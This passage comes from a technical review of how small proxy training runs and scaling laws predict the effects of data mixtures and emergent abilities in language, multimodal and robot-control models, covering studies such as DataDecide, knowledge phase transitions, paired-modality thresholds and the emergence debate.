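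The savings depend on how many mixtures the developer tries. Shukor and colleagues' small language runs took about four times as much computation as one 7-billion-parameter model. They later found that about 10 mixtures were enough for three or four data sources, and about 20 for six or eight.

For multimodal models, the joint law predicted that larger models should get more text and that the share of illustrated documents should shrink as training lengthens. In practice, mixtures chosen with the additive law worked about as well.

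The best balance between model size and data may also depend on the mixture. In a separate study of native multimodal models, Shukor and colleagues trained 76 models on each of four mixtures. With more captioned images, the best use of extra computation shifted towards training on more tokens. With more text and illustrated documents, it shifted towards larger models. The additive and joint laws cannot represent this shift because both keep α and β fixed across mixtures.

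### When equal shares do as well

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared mixing methods with the simplest alternative, taking the same amount from every source. The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of text sources. None of the existing methods beat equal shares on all six.

The exponential law of Ye and colleagues did better than equal shares on four of the six. But on the full set of seven sources, its mixture did worse, with a perplexity of 28.1 compared with 26.4 for equal shares. That perplexity rose to 37.7 when Chen and colleagues limited the proxy runs to half the computation of one full run.

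The formula explained about 99% of the variation in loss when the team fitted it to many full-length runs, so its shape was not the problem. With seven sources, however, the formula needs at least eight runs to determine its coefficients, and Chen and colleagues allowed ten, too few to average out much noise. They expected more runs to help, and the later estimate of about 20 mixtures for six to eight sources suggests they were right.

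Their own method, also called Aioli, measures the effect of each source during the main training run and adjusts the mixture as it goes. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but improved perplexity by less than 1% on average. The comparison somewhat favours equal shares, because Chen and colleagues gave every source the same weight in the average. A developer who cares much more about some sources than others could gain more from choosing the mixture carefully.

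### Whether rankings hold at larger scale

A developer can use a small proxy run to choose between data mixtures without predicting the large model's exact loss, provided that the mixture that does better in the small run also does better in the large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds by training 1,050 models on 25 data recipes, including popular web collections, filtered versions of them, and versions with code or mathematics removed. For each recipe, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size.

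The ranking of recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two recipes at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking is useful for discarding poor recipes but less reliable for finding the best of 25, because one wrong comparison at the top is enough to miss it.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, and the team often saw this happen. But none of the eight methods led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one model size with the same amount of computation.

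Reliability varied greatly between tests. Very small models could predict the ranking on easy school science questions, but even fairly large proxies did little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Replacing the proxies' scores with the probability they gave to correct answers raised the share of correct decisions on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but did not help on two mathematics tests. Proxy runs of this size could therefore help a developer predict the effect of more code on programming, but not on mathematics, where that effect is most disputed.

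Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the ranking of datasets in small runs can also depend on the training settings. Researchers usually train every proxy with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but developers tune the settings to the chosen data before a full-size run. In one example, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a web collection.

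A second term in the formula for one training step explains how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data and g_test the gradient on the test data, the change in test loss is roughly

−η (g_test · g) + (η²/2) (gᵀHg)

where η is the learning rate and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data suit the test. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh a small advantage in the first.

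Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 data recipes, this made the proxies' results match those of larger models much more closely, even though the larger models' settings had been tuned to each recipe.

| Study | Proxy parameters | Larger model | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 million | 1 billion parameters | correlation of 0.97 |
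| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | 1 billion parameters | about 80% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70 to 125 million | GPT-2 Large | correlation below 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, low learning rate | 70 to 125 million | GPT-2 Large | correlation above 0.92 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues ranked very different mixtures by their loss, while Magnusson and colleagues ranked mostly plausible recipes by test scores, which is harder. None of these experiments went beyond 1 billion parameters, and all used text. Wang and colleagues trained on each example only once and left repeated data and staged training to future work. Developers often repeat scarce images and recordings, or add them partway through training, so the low learning rate may not be enough for a multimodal mixture.

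*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that existing mixture laws extrapolate poorly to large models, and introduces one in which a mixture's effect depends on model size. The largest model tested is a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active. *Data Mixture Optimization* models the uncertainty in extrapolating from small runs, giving developers a range of likely results rather than a single number.

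Even if a ranking of mixtures is correct after pretraining, fine-tuning may change it. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the models from their nine mixtures, the average correlation between scores before and after was 0.49 at 240 million parameters and 0.59 at 1 billion. Mixtures that improved one test often worsened similar tests at the smaller size, but similar tests tended to improve together at the larger size. A trade-off found in a small proxy model may therefore disappear in a bigger one.

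### Kinds of data missing from the proxy runs

Ye and colleagues explain that mixtures are fairly easy to predict because each kind of data has a share between 0 and 1, so a new mixture always falls among those already tried. This no longer holds when a developer adds a new kind of data.

Suppose that the developer in the invented example wants to add video. If v is video's share, the law for text becomes

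text loss = 2.20 + 0.30 × exp(r + u × v)

where u is the effect of replacing text with video. There was no video in the proxy runs, so v was always zero and every value of u fits them equally well. For a mixture with 25% code and 20% video, a u of −1 gives a text loss of 2.52, and a u of 2 gives 2.77. Without video, the loss at 25% code is 2.59. The proxy runs therefore can't show even whether video would help or harm, however many of them there are and however well the law fits.

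The developer would also need a new law for the loss on video itself. Proxies trained only on text and code can't provide data for it because they can't process the frames.

A law can, however, predict the loss on data that no proxy was trained on, as long as the proxies can be tested on it. Liu and colleagues removed web text from the training data and still found a mixture of the other sources that lowered the loss on web text. Shukor and colleagues did the same for their collection of instructions and answers. In both cases, the test data was text, like the training data.

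Small shares can cause a milder version of the same problem. Shukor and colleagues report keeping every source above a 10% share, so using their law to predict the effect of 1% video would be extrapolation even if video had been one of their sources. As with the basic law, the coefficients are specific to the data used to fit them, so a law fitted to captioned clips may be wrong for raw video.

The shares in a mixture don't capture every important property of the data. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) kept the amount of each modality fixed and changed only how many examples were paired (for example, a photograph with a question about it). The loss changed considerably, although a law based only on shares would have predicted no change. Their law, which includes pairing, had an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for published laws that they had extended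 to cover pairing.

The obvious remedy is to include the new data in another set of proxy runs, but small proxies can still miss its effect. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest model sizes did not reveal the transfer from images to text. Proxies trained on too little of the new data could also be misleading, because some of the improvements that Ma and Narayanan measured began only after the number of paired examples passed a threshold.

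## Abilities that appear only past a threshold in the data

The exponential mixing law is smooth, so a small increase in a source's share always changes the predicted loss only slightly. Some learning is more abrupt. A model can train on a source for a long time and learn almost nothing from it, while another model whose training mix has a slightly larger share of that source learns much of what it contains.

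Researchers call an ability emergent if it stays near chance level up to some scale or amount of data and then improves quickly. They disagree about how many of these jumps are artefacts of scoring, but the two most controlled studies below found jumps in the loss as well. Runs below a threshold all look alike, so a forecaster can't use them to tell where the threshold is or whether there is one.

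### Facts that a model misses until they are common enough

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject and employer. The team chose these details at random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. Each time a biography appeared, its five sentences came in a new order, and each sentence followed one of five templates.

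To test a model, the team gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer. Guessing would be right 0.44% of the time. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies.

| Biographies' share of the tokens | Appearances of each biography (approximate) | Accuracy |
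|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

At a 20% share, the model did no better than guessing, even after training on each biography about 200 times. Accuracy then climbed steeply as the share increased, but not in one jump. The change was sharper in a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, which scored near zero at a 30% share and 80% at 40%.

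When the team trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long on a mixture with 20% biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero, even though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. With 45% biographies, seeing each one 450 times had been enough for 58% accuracy. Accuracy depended more on the biographies' share of the mixture than on how many times the model saw them in total.

The team also tried to predict how much training a low share would need. They fitted curves to runs with shares of 30% or more and extrapolated to 25%. At that share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as a power law predicted and more than twice as long as an exponential curve predicted.

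Model size has a threshold too. With the share fixed, accuracy was near zero in the smallest models but rose above 60% once the model was large enough. Lower shares required larger models.

Learning simple procedures followed the same pattern. In a collection of mathematical web pages, the team replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models went from failing to succeeding as their size or the share increased. One model solved 60% of the test problems after training on fewer than 5% of all possible problems, so it had learned a method rather than memorized answers.

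### The limited-capacity argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as a store with limited room. Suppose that it can hold M bits of information, and that training finds the best possible use for them. If m bits go to the facts and the rest to web text, the total loss is

loss = r × [C + p(H − m)] + (1 − r) × [E + A/(M − m)^α]

where r is the biographies' share, H is the total information in the facts, and p is how often any one fact comes up within the biographies. C and E are the losses that would remain with unlimited room. The last term is the familiar power law for model size.

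The best use of each extra bit is the one that lowers this loss most:

1. A bit used for facts lowers the loss by r × p, and this value stays the same until the model has stored every fact.
2. A bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × αA/(M − m)^(α+1). This value shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns.
3. In a small model, web text is always the better use, so the model stores no facts at all.
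4. Once the model is large enough for the two values to be equal, all further room goes to facts until it has stored them all.

A model can fail to learn facts even when it has ample capacity to store them. Earlier research suggests that a language model can store about two bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for the 70-million-parameter model. The five facts about each of the 320,000 people take up only about 15 million bits.

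In this idealised account, the change should be even sharper than in the table. If the model began to store facts at a 25% share, it should have stored all of them by about 28%. Much of the difference is probably because the account assumes complete training, whereas real runs stop sooner.

Setting the two values equal also shows how the threshold moves with model size. For small shares, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

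threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

To test this, the team trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. For each model, they found the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The separate scaling law for web text had an α of 0.283, which predicted an exponent of 1.283. A model ten times larger therefore learned facts that were about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times.

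A similar relation appears in released models. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data, and found that larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models generally knew about more obscure subjects. A power law fitted to 30 models closely predicted the thresholds of another family, OLMo. However, the relation is loose for any single model. When the team used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

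### Learning more from fewer examples

If frequency matters this much, discarding some of the data should help a model learn more. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, which had learned nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share. They kept the share at 20% but removed some biographies so that each remaining one appeared more often. Accuracy rose to 39.8% with 720,000 biographies left, but was only 1.2% with 800,000.

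Rewording the facts more briefly also helped. In an experiment where real Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the training mixture, the team added very short versions of the main facts, so each fact appeared more often while the share stayed at 10%. With one version of this mixture, the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

Because the threshold depends on model size, a small proxy model may learn nothing from a source that a large model would learn a lot from. The fitted relation suggests that a proxy one tenth the size of the planned model would be in roughly the same position relative to its threshold if it were trained on facts about 14 times as common. This remedy would need testing before anyone relied on it.

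Training was too expensive for Gu and colleagues to repeat every experiment with several random seeds. The biographies in their training data were also unusually uniform. A real source such as Wikipedia contains facts and ideas that vary in frequency and difficulty, and each may have its own threshold. Average performance across them could rise smoothly even if a model learns individual facts abruptly, which would explain how smooth mixing laws can fit well.

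### Information that exists only in pairs

The biographies were mixed only with other text. When a network trains on two modalities, there can also be a threshold in the number of paired examples. Ma and Narayanan studied this by giving a network a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken digits. The network had to answer with four digits, each of which depended on a different kind of information.

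| Position in the answer | Correct digit | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| First | The first digit in the picture | Unique to the image |
| Second | The second digit in the recording | Unique to the sound |
| Third | The third digit, which is the same in both | Redundant |
| Fourth | The last digit of the sum of the fourth seen digit and the fourth heard digit | Synergistic |

If the fourth digits are a written 7 and a spoken 5, the sum is 12 and the answer is 2. Someone who saw the 7 but heard nothing would still find all ten answers equally likely. Synergistic information is information that neither input provides alone. The total information that the two inputs give about the answer is the sum of the four parts:

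total = redundant + unique to image + unique to sound + synergistic

Ma and Narayanan designed the task so that the four parts are equal. They then kept the number of images and recordings fixed and varied how many were paired. An unpaired example had a correct answer but only one of the two inputs, with a placeholder for the other.

Only paired examples reduced the synergistic loss. Adding 24,000 unpaired images or recordings to a small dataset lowered the average loss from 1.26 to 1.10, but the network got no better at the sum. Unpaired data also helped little with the other positions until the network had seen some pairs, because every test example contained both inputs. When the team blanked out the unneeded input during testing, pairing made no difference to the first two positions.

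The synergistic loss did not fall gradually as the number of pairs grew. It stayed at chance level up to a threshold, which Ma and Narayanan describe with the rule

n* = max(2,900, 40,000/k)

where n* is the number of distinct pairs needed and k is the number of passes over the data. The network needs at least 2,900 different pairs and must see pairs about 40,000 times in total. With ten passes, the rule gives 4,000 pairs. With 20 passes it gives 2,900, because further repetition can't make up for too few distinct pairs.

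Other results in the same paper fit this rule poorly. Networks of three designs were trained for 40 passes on 32,000 images and 32,000 recordings, for which the rule gives a threshold of 2,900 pairs. They began to get the sum right at 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 pairs, and the design used in the main experiments was the one that needed 32,000. The threshold also fell from about 40,000 pairs to 20,000 and then 12,000 as the sum's weight in the total loss rose from a quarter to a half and then three quarters. The 2,900 pairs are therefore better treated as a minimum than as a typical value.

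The order of training also mattered. The synergistic loss fell by 0.60 nats (the natural-logarithm units used for loss throughout) when paired and unpaired examples were interleaved, but by only 0.15 nats when the pairs came last. When the pairs came first, the network learned the sum and then forgot it.

### A threshold that depends on the random seed

Ma and Narayanan repeated the experiment on two existing sets of questions about photographs. NLVR2 gives the model two photographs and a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence is true. The test is balanced so that neither the photographs nor the sentence alone gives any clue, which makes almost everything a model can learn from it synergistic. VQA-v2 asks ordinary questions about one photograph, and the wording of the question often reveals the answer. Only about 6% of the information in VQA-v2 is synergistic, and they found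 no such threshold there.

When a model with 210 million parameters was fine-tuned on NLVR2, some runs never got beyond chance, even though other runs with the same number of training pairs did. The median threshold was 2,552 pairs, but in the fitted distribution about two thirds of runs cross it anywhere between roughly 1,000 and 6,600. A developer who trained one proxy model on 2,500 pairs would have about an even chance of seeing no learning, and could easily conclude that the data was useless.

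### A scaling law with a gate

To predict such results, Ma and Narayanan gave each kind of information its own term:

L = E + L(redundant) + L(image) + L(sound) + L(synergistic)

Here E includes the part of the loss due to the model's limited size. The first three information terms fall smoothly as the relevant data increases. The synergistic term contains a gate:

L(synergistic) = B/(1 + (n/n*)^γ)

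where n is the number of pairs, B is the synergistic loss without any pairs, and γ sets how abruptly the loss falls. When n is far below n*, the term stays close to B. When n equals n*, it has fallen by half.

Most older scaling laws can't produce this shape, because in them an extra image either reduces the value of an extra recording or leaves it unchanged. But below the threshold, each makes the other more valuable, since together they can form the pairs that the network needs.

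The team compared their law with six older ones, most of which they had to extend to include pairing. In one test, they fitted each law to runs in which fewer than half the examples were paired and predicted the loss with full pairing. In another, they fitted the laws to small datasets and predicted the loss on larger ones. The table compares the gated law with the older law that did best on average, an extended version of Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula.

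| Task | Error at full pairing, older / gated | Error with more data, older / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20.4% / 3.3% | 11.5% / 9.3% |
| VQA-v2 | 5.0% / 3.5% | 2.3% / 3.2% |
| NLVR2 | 6.0% / 2.8% | 1.5% / 1.1% |
| Average | 10.4% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 4.5% |

The gated law predicts the effect of pairing much better than the older law does, mostly because of the digit task, but it predicts the effect of more data only slightly better. It also has 12 fitted coefficients, while the older law has eight. The 3.2% is the best result from 16 versions of the new law. The successful versions combined the gate with a discount on unpaired data that applied until the network had seen enough pairs; the gate alone was not enough. All four versions with both features had average errors below 5% at full pairing.

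All of these tasks were supervised, meaning every example came with a correct answer, and the largest model was tiny by current standards. Ma and Narayanan did not test generative pretraining, where a language model can predict a caption from an image even without a separate answer, so the thresholds there could be very different.

### Late abilities in a larger multimodal model

In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for emergent abilities in BAGEL, a ByteDance model that can both interpret and generate images. It has 14 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active. The team started from a finished language model, trained it on about 5.1 trillion tokens of text, images, video and illustrated web pages, and tested versions saved during training.

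| Ability | Tokens needed to reach 85% of the best score |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images from text | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary image editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

Some image edits require reasoning. To surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi, the model has to work out that the flower is cherry blossom before it can change the picture. Until it had trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, it tended to return the original picture almost unchanged. Its score on 350 such tasks rose from 15 to 45 out of 100 in the later part of training, but the change was not explicitly visible in the loss curves.

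The order is plausible, since the later abilities seem to build on the earlier ones. But the token counts in the table are weak evidence of thresholds. A score that rose in a straight line from zero throughout training would reach 85% of its final value at about 4.3 trillion tokens, later than any ability in the table. The reasoning score stayed low for a long time before it rose, which is better evidence of a threshold.

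Shortly before the rise, after about 2.5 trillion tokens, Deng and colleagues also increased the resolution of the images and raised the share of data that interleaves pictures or video frames with text from 25% to 45%. Performance on ordinary editing hardly changed with the higher resolution, so resolution alone may not explain the improvement, but the new mixture could. With only one training run, we cannot tell whether the model needed more tokens or more of a particular kind of data.

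### When videos of people begin to help robots

In robotics, the benefit of training on one kind of data may depend on how much of another kind the model has already learned from. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) studied whether robots can learn from videos of people, using π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements.

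The team recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. A program tracked their hands, and the team treated the hand movements as if they came from another robot. The team then fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mixture of this video and recordings of robots doing related tasks. Only the human videos showed the room, objects or rule used in each test. For example, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour.

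| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

A later version of the paper adds a task in which the robot sorts tools into a toolbox and latches the lids. Kareer and colleagues report that human video raised the score on this task by 59 percentage points.

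To find out what made this possible, the team repeated the four original experiments with models whose earlier training covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of robot tasks and scenes. Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, and clear benefits at 75% and 100%. Adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit. On the dresser task, human video did not help at 50% and may have done harm.

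In the egg task, wider robot training eventually stopped improving the model trained without human video, but it kept improving the model trained with human video. The extra robot data was making the second model better at learning from people, but a developer who tested only the first model would have concluded that the data was useless.

The exact position of the threshold is uncertain because each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts. With so few attempts at a task scored as success or failure, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of 11 to 16 percentage points. A modest benefit at 25% could have gone unnoticed, and the true relationship could be a gradual rise.

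Other studies varied the amount of human video instead of the robot training, and found smooth improvement. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that the error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours of video, up to more than 20,000 hours, and that this error strongly predicted how well real robots performed. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), robots improved with each increase in human video from zero to 7,831 hours, with the robot data held fixed. The first increase was from zero to 1,958 hours, so the experiment would have missed a threshold in that range.

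Even a little human video can help a model that already has broad robot training. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on five hours of robot data, with or without five hours of human video. In unfamiliar scenes, adding the video raised success from 20% to 40% on one task and from 30% to 45% on another. In familiar scenes, it lowered success by 10 percentage points on both tasks. These results are compatible with a threshold in robot training, because π0.5 had probably already passed it.

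### Which thresholds were predictable

Gu and colleagues came closest to predicting a threshold in advance. Their scaling law for web text gave a roughly correct estimate of how the threshold would move with model size, without using any results on the biographies. But a developer must first locate the threshold in at least one model, and the error grows with the difference in size between that model and the one being forecast. The predicted exponent implies that a model 100 times larger can learn facts about 370 times rarer, while the measured exponent implies about 200 times rarer.

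In the digit task, anyone who knew the rule for the fourth position could have predicted that the network would need pairs, but not how many. In the gated law, n* is a fitted coefficient, so estimating it requires runs on both sides of the threshold. For NLVR2, even a complete set of experiments gives only the probability that a particular run will succeed.

Deng and colleagues found BAGEL's late abilities only by testing its saved versions, partly with a new set of tasks they had written for the purpose. A developer without those tasks could have missed the improvement in reasoning.

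Kareer and colleagues suspected that transfer from human video would emerge with scale, as some abilities had in language models, but they still had to train models on both sides of the threshold to find it. Physical Intelligence's blog post *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the success of such a simple method as a surprise. The team found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data overlapped more as its robot training became broader. That overlap might give early warning of transfer, but they measured it after fine-tuning on the human videos, when a developer could simply have tested the robot.

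## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

Two models can have the same loss but different abilities, so a developer who has predicted the loss correctly still has to work out how the model will score on a particular test. Researchers disagree about how often the relationship between loss and score is regular enough to extrapolate. Nearly all the evidence comes from models trained on text alone.

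### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of emergent abilities and collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

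Failures were also easy to misread. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Performance did not depend on size alone. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that one reason may be PaLM's training data, which included more code and more languages than that of LaMDA, one of the larger models.

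Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
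|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by only 15 percentage points between the second row and the fourth, but the test score rises from 11% to 60%. In the first row, the model gets half the tokens right, yet it would have about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of the number of correct answers. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BigBench appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice.

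They even created a jump on purpose. In a set of small image networks, the average error in reconstructing photographs fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share reconstructed to within a strict error limit rose abruptly.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that scoring may explain many of the reported cases of emergent abilities, and they don't rule out that language models can have them. A sudden jump in score can also matter in practice when the underlying improvement is smooth, since a sum with one wrong digit is of little use.

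Their argument suggests forecasting a score by extrapolating the accuracy per token and calculating the score from it. But when answers are long, a small error in the extrapolated accuracy causes a large error in the score. For a 100-token answer, an accuracy of 0.99 per token gives a score of 37%, and 0.995 gives 61%. The calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers.

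Multiple-choice tests only require a model to choose one option, so compounding can't explain jumps in their scores. These scores depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model answers correctly because it gives the right option a probability of 30% and no other option more than 25%. If a larger model gives the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%, it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies this as a major reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, based on five families of models and twelve tests. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong options change.

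Some jumps remain even with gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. This probability stayed flat until the models' loss fell to a certain level, then rose.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It had improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that always gives each of four options 25%, so the improvement was not evidence of knowledge.

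Scoring therefore explains many jumps, especially on tests with long exact answers, but not all of them.

### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues propose using loss to predict when an ability will appear. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and ran 12 tests on saved versions of each model. Models of different sizes scored similarly when they had the same loss.

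On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues describe such an ability with the rule

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. A scaling law then gives the model size at which the loss should cross the threshold.

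Even a good loss forecast leaves the model size needed to reach the threshold uncertain. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the basic law as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the threshold loss of 2.2 at about 5.7 billion parameters. If the predicted loss could be wrong by 2.5% in either direction, the required size could be anywhere between about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, roughly a fivefold range of computation. These sizes are only illustrative, because the threshold and the law come from different data.

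Researchers also have to find the threshold by training models that cross it. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and none clearly rose above chance on the four harder tests, so those runs alone would not have revealed the threshold.

A loss threshold found on one body of data may not apply to another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that pretraining loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Adding a modality changes the data, so the correspondence may no longer hold.

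### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to locate a threshold before any model had crossed it. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model. More examples raise that loss further.

They fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, and fitted the scores with

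score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score before the ability appears, A is how fast the score rises afterwards, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fitted E as a function of the number of examples, n:

E(n) = k × (log n)^a + C

Reducing n to the small number of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for a model without fine-tuning. The team checked these predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold.

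Under the basic law, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about five times as much computation, so a prediction could fall within that margin and still be off by a factor of about five in computation. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

To see how early the method worked, Snell and colleagues removed the most advanced of the small models and predicted again. The method could predict the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, it needed models trained with about half. Predictions from weaker models failed. The researchers note that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but on tasks where small models already had some success.

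They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The largest released LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the prediction remains untested.

The method can help a developer who suspects that a particular ability is close. It needs training examples for that ability, so it cannot predict which unexpected abilities will appear.

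### Shared factors behind many tests

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided the expense of training a series of models by using ones that other developers had already released. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common tests, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the differences.

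Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The first is close to an average of all the tests. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming.

For a new test with score y, their law is

log[y / (1 − y)] ≈ b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + c

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors. Within a family, each factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how much of each factor they gain from the same computation. This lets a forecaster combine models that were trained in very different ways.

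Ruan and colleagues report that the law predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

The factors capture only differences that show up in the chosen tests. All eight tests use text, so an ability to judge motion in a video would have no factor of its own. A forecaster could add video tests, but would need scores from many models that accept video. A new data mixture may change how quickly a model family improves on each factor, and the developer can't measure that rate without training at least a few models on the mixture.

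### Two-step laws and irregular scores

The most direct approach is to predict the loss from model size and data, then the test score from the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, developed a two-step law of this kind using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The second step has the form

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

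where L is the loss on a held-out collection of text, and a, b and c are fitted to smaller models. They fitted the relationship to an average over many tasks, which hides irregularities in individual tasks.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks individually. Scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores worsened with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to reveal a clear curve, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

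The 39% describes the shapes of these curves, not the chance that a forecast will be right. The models were also small by current standards, and some of the flat curves might rise at larger sizes. Still, many of the tasks came from widely used tests, so irregular curves are clearly not limited to obscure tasks.

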